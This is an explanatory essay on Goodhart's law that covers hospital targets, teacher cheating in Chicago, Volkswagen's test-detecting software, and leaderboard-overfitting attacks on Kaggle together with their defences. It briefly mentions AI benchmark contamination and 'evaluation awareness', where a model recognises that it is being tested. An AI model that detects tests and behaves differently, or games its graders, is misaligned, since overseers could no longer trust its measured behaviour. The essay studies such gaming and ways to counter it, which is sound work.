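# Goodhart's law when those being measured know how the measure works

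## Two ways a measure can fail

Under Goodhart's law, a statistic tends to lose its value as evidence once people use it to hand out rewards and penalties. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, writing about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The common wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities. Both versions cover two failures that are easy to confuse. A measure can be an imperfect stand-in from the start, or it can work tolerably well until the people being measured learn how it works and act on that knowledge.

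English hospitals in the 2000s had both problems. The government's goal was for patients in emergency departments to get care quickly. Its measure, or proxy, was the share of patients whom staff saw within four hours. The government was the evaluator, since it designed the measure and acted on the results, and the hospitals were the optimisers, since they could raise the figure.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a case study by Bevan and Hood of how the hospitals responded to the target. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, which may have sped up emergency care at the expense of patients whose operations the target did not count. Some gamed the target, raising the score without a matching gain in the goal, by keeping patients waiting in queues of ambulances or by putting stretchers in hallways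 and counting them as beds. According to official figures, staff saw 90% of patients in under four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients reported waiting less than four hours.

Some of the 21-point gap would probably have existed without any target, because patients misremember and because a patient and a hospital may start the clock at different moments. That part is proxy error, a gap between measure and goal that exists whether or not anyone knows the measure. The rest is gaming, or adversarial Goodhart. The hospitals knew the rule, had their own aims, and changed what the rule recorded. The two published percentages are not enough to determine how large each part was.

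### Benchmarks, holdout sets and graders

In artificial intelligence, the usual measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the procedure. Researchers split the data in two. Model builders can do anything they like with the training part, then compete to rank highest on the other part, called the holdout set. They are supposed to keep the holdout set out of training, because a model can memorise examples it has already seen, and only unseen ones give an estimate of how it will do on new cases. A public table called a leaderboard lists the scores. These scores also matter outside research; Hardt mentions technology executives reciting to shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

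Something also has to turn an answer into a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, calls this a grader, which can be code, another AI model, or a person. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the grader is code. The model receives a real bug report from a public software project and writes a repair, and the grader runs the project's own tests. The repair counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. The goal is programming skill, and the measure is the share of repairs that pass.

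Proxy error can occur in benchmarks even when the systems being tested do nothing to cause it. A task might tell a model to write a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in only one folder, so a competent model that saves it elsewhere fails. Anthropic also describes a flight-booking task in which the grader failed its model Opus 4.5, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

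### One test, before and after the announcement

A small calculation separates the two failures. Suppose a college sets an admission test. Call an applicant's real preparation for college G and the test score M. Luck comes in on the day as well: a bad night's sleep, a good guess, a passage on a subject the applicant happens to know. So

M = G + noise,

which is also the simplest model in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), a paper that sorts Goodhart effects into four types. Let G and the noise be independent of each other, let both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and let each have variance 1. (Variance measures spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean.) Variances of independent quantities add up, so M has variance 2.

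Now take an applicant who scores 2 points above the mean. The best estimate of how far her G lies above its own mean is her lead multiplied by a slope,

slope = Cov(M, G) / Var(M) = 1/2,

where the covariance on top measures how far M and G move together. It equals 1 here, the variance of G, because the noise has nothing to do with G. Her expected G is therefore 1 point above the mean. Half the spread in scores is luck, so on average half of any lead is luck too.

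This shrinkage is unavoidable with an inexact measure, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, but it does little damage. The top scorer is still the best choice, since half of a large lead is more than half of a small one. The college can also correct for the shrinkage. It gives the test to some students with nothing at stake, follows them through their courses, and fits a line predicting their course results from their scores, which has a slope of about 0.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about reasoning agents, ranks this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat and advises "just use Bayes", which means discounting each score by what is already known about the usual spread of ability and of luck.

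The reassuring result depends on the bell curve. Suppose the marking software mistakenly adds 50 points to one script in a thousand. In a large field, the highest score then almost certainly comes from the bug, and picking the top scorer is close to picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when such extreme errors are common enough, pushing harder on the measure can become useless for the goal, or even harm it. In this example, though, nobody is gaming the measure, and the college could find the bug by checking old scripts.

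So far no applicant has had a reason to prepare for this test. Now the college describes the test and announces that scores will decide who gets in. Applicants buy practice papers and hire tutors. We assume, harshly, that this coaching raises M but not G.

If coaching adds exactly 3 points to every score, only the average changes. An applicant 2 points above the new mean still has an expected G of 1. A college with a fixed pass mark would admit too many people, but one that compares applicants with each other would select as well as before.

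Applicants differ, though, in money, time and talent for tests. Suppose the gain from coaching still averages 3 points but varies among applicants with variance 2, independently of G and of luck. The variance of M is now 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The covariance with G is still 1, so the slope drops to 1/4, and the same 2-point lead implies an expected G of only 0.5. A college that still halves every lead, based on its earlier data, will estimate that applicant's G at 1.

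| | Variance of M | Expected G at a 2-point lead | Average G of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Everyone gains 3 points | 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Gains vary, with variance 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The last column is for a college that admits the top tenth of scorers. Its new intake is weaker than the old one, 0.88 against 1.24. But the admitted students' leads over the average score have grown to about 3.5 points on average, so a college that halves those leads will estimate the new intake at about 1.75, well above the old intake's 1.24.

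### Why earlier data cannot show the adversarial effect

The college could not have obtained the figure of 0.25 from any amount of earlier data, because the spread due to coaching was zero in those data and a larger sample would only have made the estimated slope of 0.5 more precise. Proxy error, however, can be measured in advance. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government evaluators recommend comparing the automatic grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This check is useful, but it measures only proxy error if the sample comes from before anybody tuned a system to that grader.

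Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) builds a model around this difference. Its naive decision-maker estimates the link between data and quality before announcing a rule, and the estimate stops being accurate once people respond to the rule. In this model, too, the data become less informative only because people differ in their ability to game the rule.

Collecting new data after the announcement only partly solves the problem. If a college re-estimates the slope at 0.25 and gives the score less weight, coaching becomes less worthwhile. Applicants then buy less of it, so the new estimate also becomes wrong.

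In the third row of the table, coaching accounts for half the spread in scores and G for only a quarter, so the test has become a better guide to who had coaching than to who is ready for college. Frankel and Kartik (2019) derive the general pattern in *Muddled Information*. As the stakes rise, or as the signal gets easier to manipulate, observers learn more about people's gaming ability and less about the quality they want to measure.

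All of this assumes that coaching is unrelated to G, but some evidence casts doubt on that. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) used a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as the entrance exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with richer students paying for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores were better predictors of how students did at college.

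The worked example can produce the same result. If the correlation between applicants' gains from coaching and their G is above about 0.44, the coached scores follow G more closely than the uncoached ones did. The slope still falls, to about 0.31 at that correlation, so a college that keeps halving every lead would choose its students better than before but still overestimate them. The Brazilian result therefore counts against the claim that gaming always makes a ranking worse, but not against the narrower claim that an evaluator cannot carry over a correction learned before people responded.

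### How an optimiser learns about an evaluation

An optimiser can learn the rule most easily when the evaluator publishes it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on openness in AI, concedes that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, and finds no good parallel for this in computer security. It still favours disclosure, partly because outsiders who want to check a system for bias need to know what it optimises. Evaluators who publish benchmarks often release the questions as well as the rule. Copies of the questions can then end up in models' training data, a problem known as contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk.

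People can work out a scoring rule from repeated scores even if the evaluator never publishes it. For example, a contestant who can retake a quiz of ten true-or-false questions as often as she likes, seeing only her total, can get every answer right without reading the questions. She changes one answer at a time and keeps the change if her total goes up, so she needs at most ten changes. A leaderboard that accepts many submissions leaks information about its holdout set in much the same way.

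An optimiser can also infer from the situation that a test is under way. For example, a waiter who recognises a restaurant critic can tell that the service is being judged without a published rule or a history of past reviews. When an AI model can tell that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In AI, the optimiser may be the company that builds the model, the training process, or the model itself, and these may not all have the same information. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists several ways builders can raise a benchmark score: training on public data that contains the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes. It argues that as these practices continue, the score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself".

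Knowledge does no harm on its own. A runner may know exactly how a stopwatch works and still have no cheaper way to a good time than running fast. In their model of manipulable data, Frankel and Kartik put the motive and the cost into one expression. Let each extra point of score bring a reward of β, for instance a larger scholarship, and let the cost of inflating a score grow with the square of the inflation. An applicant keeps going until one more point costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

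inflation = m × β × γ.

Here γ is her own gaming ability and m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. Because the three multiply, inflation is zero if any one of them is zero, however much the applicant knows. The damage also depends strongly on the reward. If the college in the example halved the weight it put on the score, every applicant's inflation would halve and its variance would fall from 2 to 0.5. The slope would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, and a 2-point lead would again imply an expected G of 0.8.

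## Banks, schools and car makers: rules known to the ruled, 1975–2015

The equations behind Goodhart's remark had worked well for years. In the early 1970s the Bank of England, where Goodhart was an adviser, was paying more attention to the money supply as a guide to policy. Its economists used the equations to explain changes in the money supply from incomes, prices and interest rates, and in 1972 one of them concluded that the equations were accurate enough to be useful to policymakers.

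In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Graham Hacche fitted the money-demand equations to data from 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest, the forecast was too low in nine quarters, and by a statistically significant margin in eight. For narrow money, which excludes those deposits, the forecast error was statistically significant in only two quarters. Over the same period, narrow money grew by about 20% and broad money by about 75%.

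Hacche mainly blamed a reform by the Bank itself. In September 1971 the Bank dropped its ceilings on lending, and the large high-street banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. The banks began to compete for big deposits, and companies moved money into them. At times a company could borrow from its bank at a lower rate than the money market paid on deposits, so some companies borrowed only to deposit the money again. This raised the total without changing what anybody bought or sold, and the companies didn't need to know that the Bank was watching the total to do it.

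In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that central banks in different countries each tended to target the definition of money that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the definitions that central banks had chosen. Luck does not easily explain that difference. The steadiest of several relationships probably owes some of its steadiness to chance, so it should become somewhat less steady afterwards, but only until it is about as steady as the others. Goodhart calls the law a "throwaway line" and says it rested on limited observation.

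Goodhart's sentence is about a regularity, in this case the link between money and national income. The Bank could still count the money, but it could infer less from the count. Strathern's slogan is about a measure, such as a university's rating, that itself becomes unreliable, so it covers faked figures more naturally than Goodhart's sentence does. Neither version mentions what people know about the rule, although some later writers hold that deliberate, informed responses were behind the law from the start. McIntyre (2000) quotes the explanation in a popular reference book, *Pears Cyclopaedia*, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. A bank might do this to avoid a control, but it might equally do it to attract more customers.

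Goodhart also had doubts about the evaluators. Officials who have announced a target want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

### Corruption and anticipation

The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of his own law at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. His published paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), contains two "pessimistic laws" that people now usually treat as one. The more decisions depend on a social indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the greater the damage to the activity it measures.

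Some police forces came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. An officer could improve the rate by not recording a complaint until somebody had solved the crime, which corrupts the number. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed, which corrupts the justice system as well.

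Campbell's clearest case comes from Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each child's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a better score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but not once scores became the aim of the teaching. He described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

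In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) described a similar breakdown that occurs without corruption. He pointed out that the equations economists use to forecast an economy summarise the decisions of firms and households, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, expectations change, and the old equations no longer hold.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Firms have more reason to buy now if they expect the credit to end next year than if they believe it is permanent. Using plausible figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, he calculated that a credit firms expect to be brief could have about seven times the immediate effect of an equally large permanent one. In a less extreme comparison, with a credit that is typically available for one year after five years without it, the ratio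 was about 4.5. An economist who used the estimated response to one kind of credit to predict the response to the other would be badly wrong.

Of the three arguments, only Lucas's explicitly requires people to know the rule, or at least to have beliefs about it. He added that outsiders can predict the response only when people understand the new policy. If a government changes policy without announcing it, people find out gradually, and the equations change in ways that nobody can forecast. Policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond therefore "must take the latter into their confidence". Campbell's law mentions only pressure, though in practice nobody falsifies a number without knowing that it matters to someone. Goodhart's law requires no knowledge of the rule, as the companies that redeposited their loans show.

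The firms in Lucas's argument know the policy but aren't trying to mislead anyone. They would buy the same machines even if no statistician were counting them. In adversarial Goodhart, the people being measured know the policy, as these firms do, but also want to mislead, as Campbell's contractors did.

### When only half of the job is measured

A teacher can also damage the goal through honest work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores to show how. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

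In the model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) for a job with several tasks. The employer cannot see the worker's effort, only noisy measurements of some of its results, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus that rises with those measurements. The worker knows this pay formula and decides how much effort to put into each task.

A simplified case has two tasks. A teacher spends t₁ hours a week preparing test drill and t₂ hours preparing discussion and writing, which the test does not cover. Let her personal cost be

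C = (t₁² + t₁t₂ + t₂²)/3 − 4(t₁ + t₂).

The first part is fatigue. The t₁t₂ term means that an extra hour on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring. The part after the minus sign is her enjoyment of the work, which is why she does some of it without a bonus.

The school now pays a bonus b for each hour's worth of progress on the test. She adds hours of drill until the last one costs her b, and hours of discussion until the last one costs her nothing:

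(2t₁ + t₂)/3 − 4 = b,
(t₁ + 2t₂)/3 − 4 = 0.

The solution is t₁ = 4 + 2b and t₂ = 4 − b. Each unit of bonus adds two hours of drill and takes away one hour of discussion. She spends less time on discussion because the extra drill has made her more tired, not because she enjoys discussion any less.

Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that the value to the school is t₁ × t₂.

| Bonus b | Hours of drill | Hours of discussion | Value to the school |
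|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works more in total. By b = 2 the gain is gone, and at b = 4 the teaching is worthless by the school's own standard. But progress on the test rises with each increase in the bonus shown in the table, so a school that looked only at test results would keep raising the bonus.

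The best bonus is smaller still once the teacher's costs are counted. Her personal cost rises by b², and the school must raise her salary to cover this or lose her. The bonus that maximises value minus cost is 2/3. Test scores also depend partly on luck, and a teacher who dislikes uncertain pay will want compensation for it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this compensation equals half her aversion to risk, times the variance of the luck, times b². If her aversion times the variance is 2, the best bonus drops to 1/2.

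Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrated on a harsher case, in which how tired the teacher gets depends only on total hours, not on how they are split between drill and discussion. Then even the smallest bonus for drill makes the teacher spend every hour on it. If the school cannot do without discussion, the best contract is a flat salary, as the critics of test-based pay had argued. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered this as a partial explanation of why so many employees get fixed wages even when good measures of their output exist.

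The result depends on the two tasks competing for the teacher's effort. If drill made discussion easier to prepare, a bonus for drill would increase both. The result also depends on the school being unable to measure both tasks. If it could, and paid 3 for each, the teacher in the example would spend seven hours on each, and the value would be 49 instead of 10. Where an employer can't measure both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest redesigning jobs. One teacher could teach basic skills with strong incentives, and another could teach higher-level thinking for a salary that depends much less on results.

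### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils answers to the statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. She raised scores without teaching even the tested skills, which is a different problem from neglecting untested subjects. Steven Levitt later said in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* that neither side in the debate over high-stakes testing had worried about outright cheating. The stakes could be very high, with some states making entire school staffs reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*

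Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, studied how common cheating was in Chicago's public schools. They had every pupil's answer to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, for grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating in each classroom.

One sign of cheating was a large rise in scores that did not last. A good teacher's pupils should keep most of what they have learned, but a faked gain disappears the next year unless the next teacher cheats too. In one suspect classroom, scores rose by an average of 1.7 grade equivalents, compared with the normal one per school year, and then fell the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its gains in the current year and in the next. Classes that ranked high in the current year and low in the next scored highest on this indicator.

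The other sign of cheating was an unusual pattern of answers within a class. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of questions on many pupils' sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance, given each pupil's past and future scores and background. They also checked how closely the answers in a class agreed overall, whether the agreement was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

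Either sign can occur without cheating, but in honest classrooms the two were almost unrelated. If each sign flags 5% of classes and the signs are unrelated, about one class in 400 will have both by chance. A much larger overlap suggests cheating, and its size indicates roughly how much. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed many moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves, and it could not detect subtler help such as extra time.

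They backed up the estimate in several ways. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, they found little sign of cheating. Signs of cheating in mathematics strongly predicted signs of cheating in reading. In the most convincing check, the school system cooperated in giving some classes a new test under conditions that left teachers no chance to cheat. Scores dropped sharply in the suspect classes, while classes not under suspicion kept their gains.

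Cheating also increased with the incentive to cheat. After new leadership took over the school system in 1996, test results mattered much more, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. It was rarer where it was harder, as in mixed-grade rooms where pupils sat two different exams at once, and where teachers had less to gain, as in classes with many pupils whose scores did not count in the official results. This pattern is hard to explain by a fixed group of dishonest teachers who would cheat under any rule.

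The detection method is also a measure that teachers can learn to evade. Jacob and Levitt applied it to tests that teachers had administered before the method was public, so the teachers could not have planned around it. A teacher who had read *Rotten Apples* could change scattered questions, different ones for each pupil, which Jacob and Levitt describe as a more sophisticated way to cheat. The supervised retest does not have this weakness, because a teacher who knows all about it still can't alter the answer sheets.

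### The Volkswagen emissions test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to detect an official emissions test, and the readings the cars produced in that test were genuine. American law limits how much a car may emit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems. The limit is meant to keep exhaust clean on the road, but emissions are measured in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The government publishes the procedure, so every manufacturer knows it in advance.

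Software in Volkswagen diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 could detect the official emissions test, according to a notice of violation that the United States Environmental Protection Agency issued on 18 September 2015. It did so by tracking steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During the test, the software ran the pollution controls in full, under settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", after the laboratory rollers. In ordinary driving it used a "road calibration" that weakened the controls, and nitrogen oxide emissions were 10 to 40 times the compliant level, depending on the kind of driving. The agency estimated that about 482,000 of the cars were in the United States. A second notice that November covered cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the permitted amount.

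The laboratory test did not reveal the problem. According to the notice, the agencies learned of it in May 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of high emissions from two Volkswagen models on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work. For about a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and it issued a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's air regulator tested the recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after it became clear that the two agencies would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

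### What a repeat test reveals

By 2015, evaluators had seen at least three ways for those who understood a measure to get a good score on it. Repeating the same test under supervision would expose only one of them.

| Response | Result of a supervised repeat | Remedies tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching to the test | Scores hold up, because pupils have learned to answer such questions | Weaker rewards, separate jobs, several indicators |
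| Falsifying results | Scores fall | Supervised retests, statistical detection, outside evaluators |
| Recognising the test | The car passes again | Measurement in ordinary use, unfamiliar tests |

The Chicago retest could not have distinguished a class that had learned mathematics from one that had only practised Iowa-style questions, because both would have kept their gains. A supervised laboratory retest of Volkswagen's cars would have been misleading, because the software was designed to detect controlled conditions.

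Campbell suggested using several imperfect indicators instead of one, while acknowledging that another researcher, Ridgway, doubted this would help. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model partly supports Ridgway's doubt. A second indicator protects the task it measures, but the teacher can still take time from tasks that neither indicator covers. Campbell put more weight on outside scrutiny. An outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors were doing, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union acted as watchdog.

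On 25 September 2015, after the Volkswagen case, the Environmental Protection Agency told car makers that it might also test their vehicles under driving conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use, to look for software that recognises a test. A manufacturer can't program a car to recognise a test if it doesn't know what the test will look like. However, the results of such tests are harder to compare, because traffic, weather and hills change from one drive to the next. Fixed laboratory procedures exist largely to remove that variation.

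## Learning the answers from the scoreboard: machine-learning competitions, 2015–2019

The organisers of a machine-learning competition keep the answers secret but return a score for every attempt, and a patient contestant can learn a lot about the answers from the scores alone. Contestants have less direct access than the teachers in Chicago, who had the answer sheets, or Volkswagen's engineers, who could read the laboratory procedure.

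Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010, gives contestants a training set with answers, called labels, and a test set without them. In the simplest kind of contest, every label is a yes or a no. A contestant builds a model, uses it to predict the label of each test case, and submits the predictions. Kaggle randomly splits the hidden labels into a public part, typically about 30% in 2015, and a private part, and does not tell contestants which cases are in which part. It scores each submission on the public part and immediately posts the result on a public leaderboard. It keeps the scores on the private part secret until the contest closes, and only those scores determine who wins.

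### Four hundred random guesses

In 2015 Moritz Hardt described a way to climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data. He called it "wacky boosting", after boosting, a standard technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one. The contestant submits k lists of labels chosen by coin toss and keeps the lists that score above 50%. She then takes a majority vote among those lists for each case and submits the result.

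To see why this works, let n be the number of public labels. A random list gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1/(2√n). About k/2 of the lists land above one half. The upper half of a bell curve lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so a kept list is right about any given public label with probability

p = 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

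When n is 4,000, that is 50.6%, which is hardly better than a coin. The gain comes from the vote. On each public label, k/2 lists vote, and the expected number of correct votes exceeds half of them by (k/2) × 0.4/√n. Luck moves the count by about √(k/2)/2, just as it moves the number of heads in k/2 coin tosses. Dividing the expected lead by the luck gives

z = 0.56 × √(k/n).

The majority is right when luck does not wipe out the lead. For small z this has a probability of about 1/2 + 0.4z, so

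public score ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n).

With 400 submissions and 4,000 public labels, √(k/n) is 0.32 and the public score comes to about 57%. The score on the private labels stays at 50%, because the contestant is taking a majority vote of random lists that she chose by their public scores, which contain no information about the private labels.

| Submissions | Luckiest single list, public score | Majority vote, public score | Majority vote, private score |
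|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

A contestant who submitted many random lists and kept the one with the best score would gain very little from extra attempts. The vote does much better because it uses all the earlier scores to design the last submission. The result is adaptive overfitting, in which the final list fits one holdout set but not the wider population of cases the set came from.

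The attack also takes fewer submissions than changing one answer at a time, which works on a ten-question quiz. If 4,000 of 12,000 labels are public, 400 single changes affect only about 133 public labels and raise the score by less than two percentage points. Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack. Kaggle rounded to about five decimal places, but the attack works with scores accurate to only about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 public labels. Rounding to five places would start to interfere only if there were more than ten billion public labels.

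Hardt simulated the method on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool. The contest was already over and he never had the hidden labels, so he modeled them from information that Kaggle had released. The labels were numbers rather than yes or no, so he began with two candidate lists of predictions, mixed them at random case by case, and kept the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two. In the simulation, the error fell from 0.462311, which would have ranked 146th on the public leaderboard, to 0.451868, which would have ranked 6th. This took about 700 submissions, and one real team had made 671. Hardt warned readers not to treat the numbers as definitive.

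He also thought that an analyst might run the method without meaning any harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that the method resembles selective ensembling, in which an analyst combines the models that scored well. So the person optimising the score may be cheating or may just trust the leaderboard too much, and the inflated score looks the same either way.

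Neither of them wins money on Kaggle, which awards prizes based on the private labels. Most research benchmarks have no private labels. Researchers test on the same holdout set for years and publish the scores, so this kind of inflation could be mistaken for scientific progress.

### Returning less information

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, starts from the idea that an analyst can overfit a holdout set only to the extent that she learns about it. If she gets exact averages from the holdout set, the amount of data needed to keep the answers accurate can grow in proportion to the number of questions she asks. Adding random noise to each answer reduces this growth to roughly the square root of the number of questions.

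The noise works by making the analysis differentially private, a condition that computer scientists had developed to protect personal records. An analysis is differentially private if replacing any single record hardly changes the probability of any result. Dwork and colleagues proved that conclusions from such an analysis also hold, with high probability, for the population the data were drawn from. Roughly, this is because a finding that hardly depends on any one record cannot depend much on the quirks of the sample.

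Their practical proposal was a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. If a model does about as well on the holdout set as on the training set, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing more. If the two results differ by more than a threshold, it returns a noisy estimate of the true value. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a fuller account by the same group, adds a budget that is used up mainly when the analyst overfits, and the algorithm stops answering once the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer is exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst does not overfit the training set too often.

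Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, adapted the idea to competitions. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the old best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best published score is 70%. If a submission scores 70.6%, the Ladder repeats 70%. If a submission scores 71.4%, it publishes 71% as the new best, rounding to the nearest step.

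The proof works by counting. If the step size is η, the best score can improve at most about 1/η times. Anyone can therefore reconstruct the entire feedback from a short list of which submissions improved the score, and to what value. Since there are few such lists, a contestant can be led to only a limited number of different submissions, and the holdout set has to be accurate only for those. A smaller step reveals more, while a larger step makes the leaderboard coarser. With the best compromise, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

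(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions k now appears only inside a logarithm, whereas under wacky boosting the error grows with √k. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

This is a worst-case guarantee, and it is very weak for a small contest. With 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, it limits the error only to somewhat over 20 percentage points, well above what wacky boosting achieves. In simulations, though, the Ladder did much better. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size, requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error. They also adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining only the lists that had improved the best score. Among 400 random lists, only six or seven can be expected to beat everything before them, so the attacker has that many to combine instead of 200. The Ladder's final score was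 no further from the true value than chance would explain.

They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest using the Ladder. The rankings barely changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten. Because that contest had seen little overfitting, the replay could show that the Ladder did no harm, but it could not show that the Ladder was needed.

A contestant who opens several accounts can get around a Ladder that runs separately for each team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds. Blum and Hardt had suggested instead running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, which removes the need to trust that each team has only one account.

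*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presented a new attack that caused a large bias in the original Ladder algorithm. Hardt's remedy, the "Shaky Ladder", adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to the published score. Its error shrinks like 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of labels, faster than the earlier 1/n^(1/3). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million labels would give an error of 0.4 percentage points instead of 1. Hardt also proved that no algorithm whose published scores stay close to the actual holdout scores can improve on the older rate, so some of the extra protection has to come from giving contestants less accurate scores.

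### What happened on Kaggle

None of this shows how often real contestants overfit. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle had scored every submission on both the public and private parts of the test set, so a much higher public score would suggest adaptive overfitting.

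There was very little sign that competitors had learned the answers from the scoreboard. In the 34 contests that scored plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, but each gap had another likely cause. In one contest, the split between public and private cases was not properly random. Another had only 90 public cases, and a third used brain recordings from only seven people.

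Public and private scores stayed close even in contests with many submissions. In a speech-recognition contest, participants made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public cases. For k submissions and n public cases, the worst-case error is of order √(k/n), which here is too large to rule out any gap between the two scores. Yet among the top tenth of submissions, private scores were about one point higher than public ones. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth had public scores inflated by about one point.

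Roelofs and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test, calculating how often chance alone would produce gaps as large as those they saw. Most of the large contests had more unlikely gaps than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, while each team's first submission looked closest to chance. Gradual overfitting would produce this pattern, but so can similar models, because chance affects their scores in similar ways. Either way, the effects were too small to matter much for a contest's outcome. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

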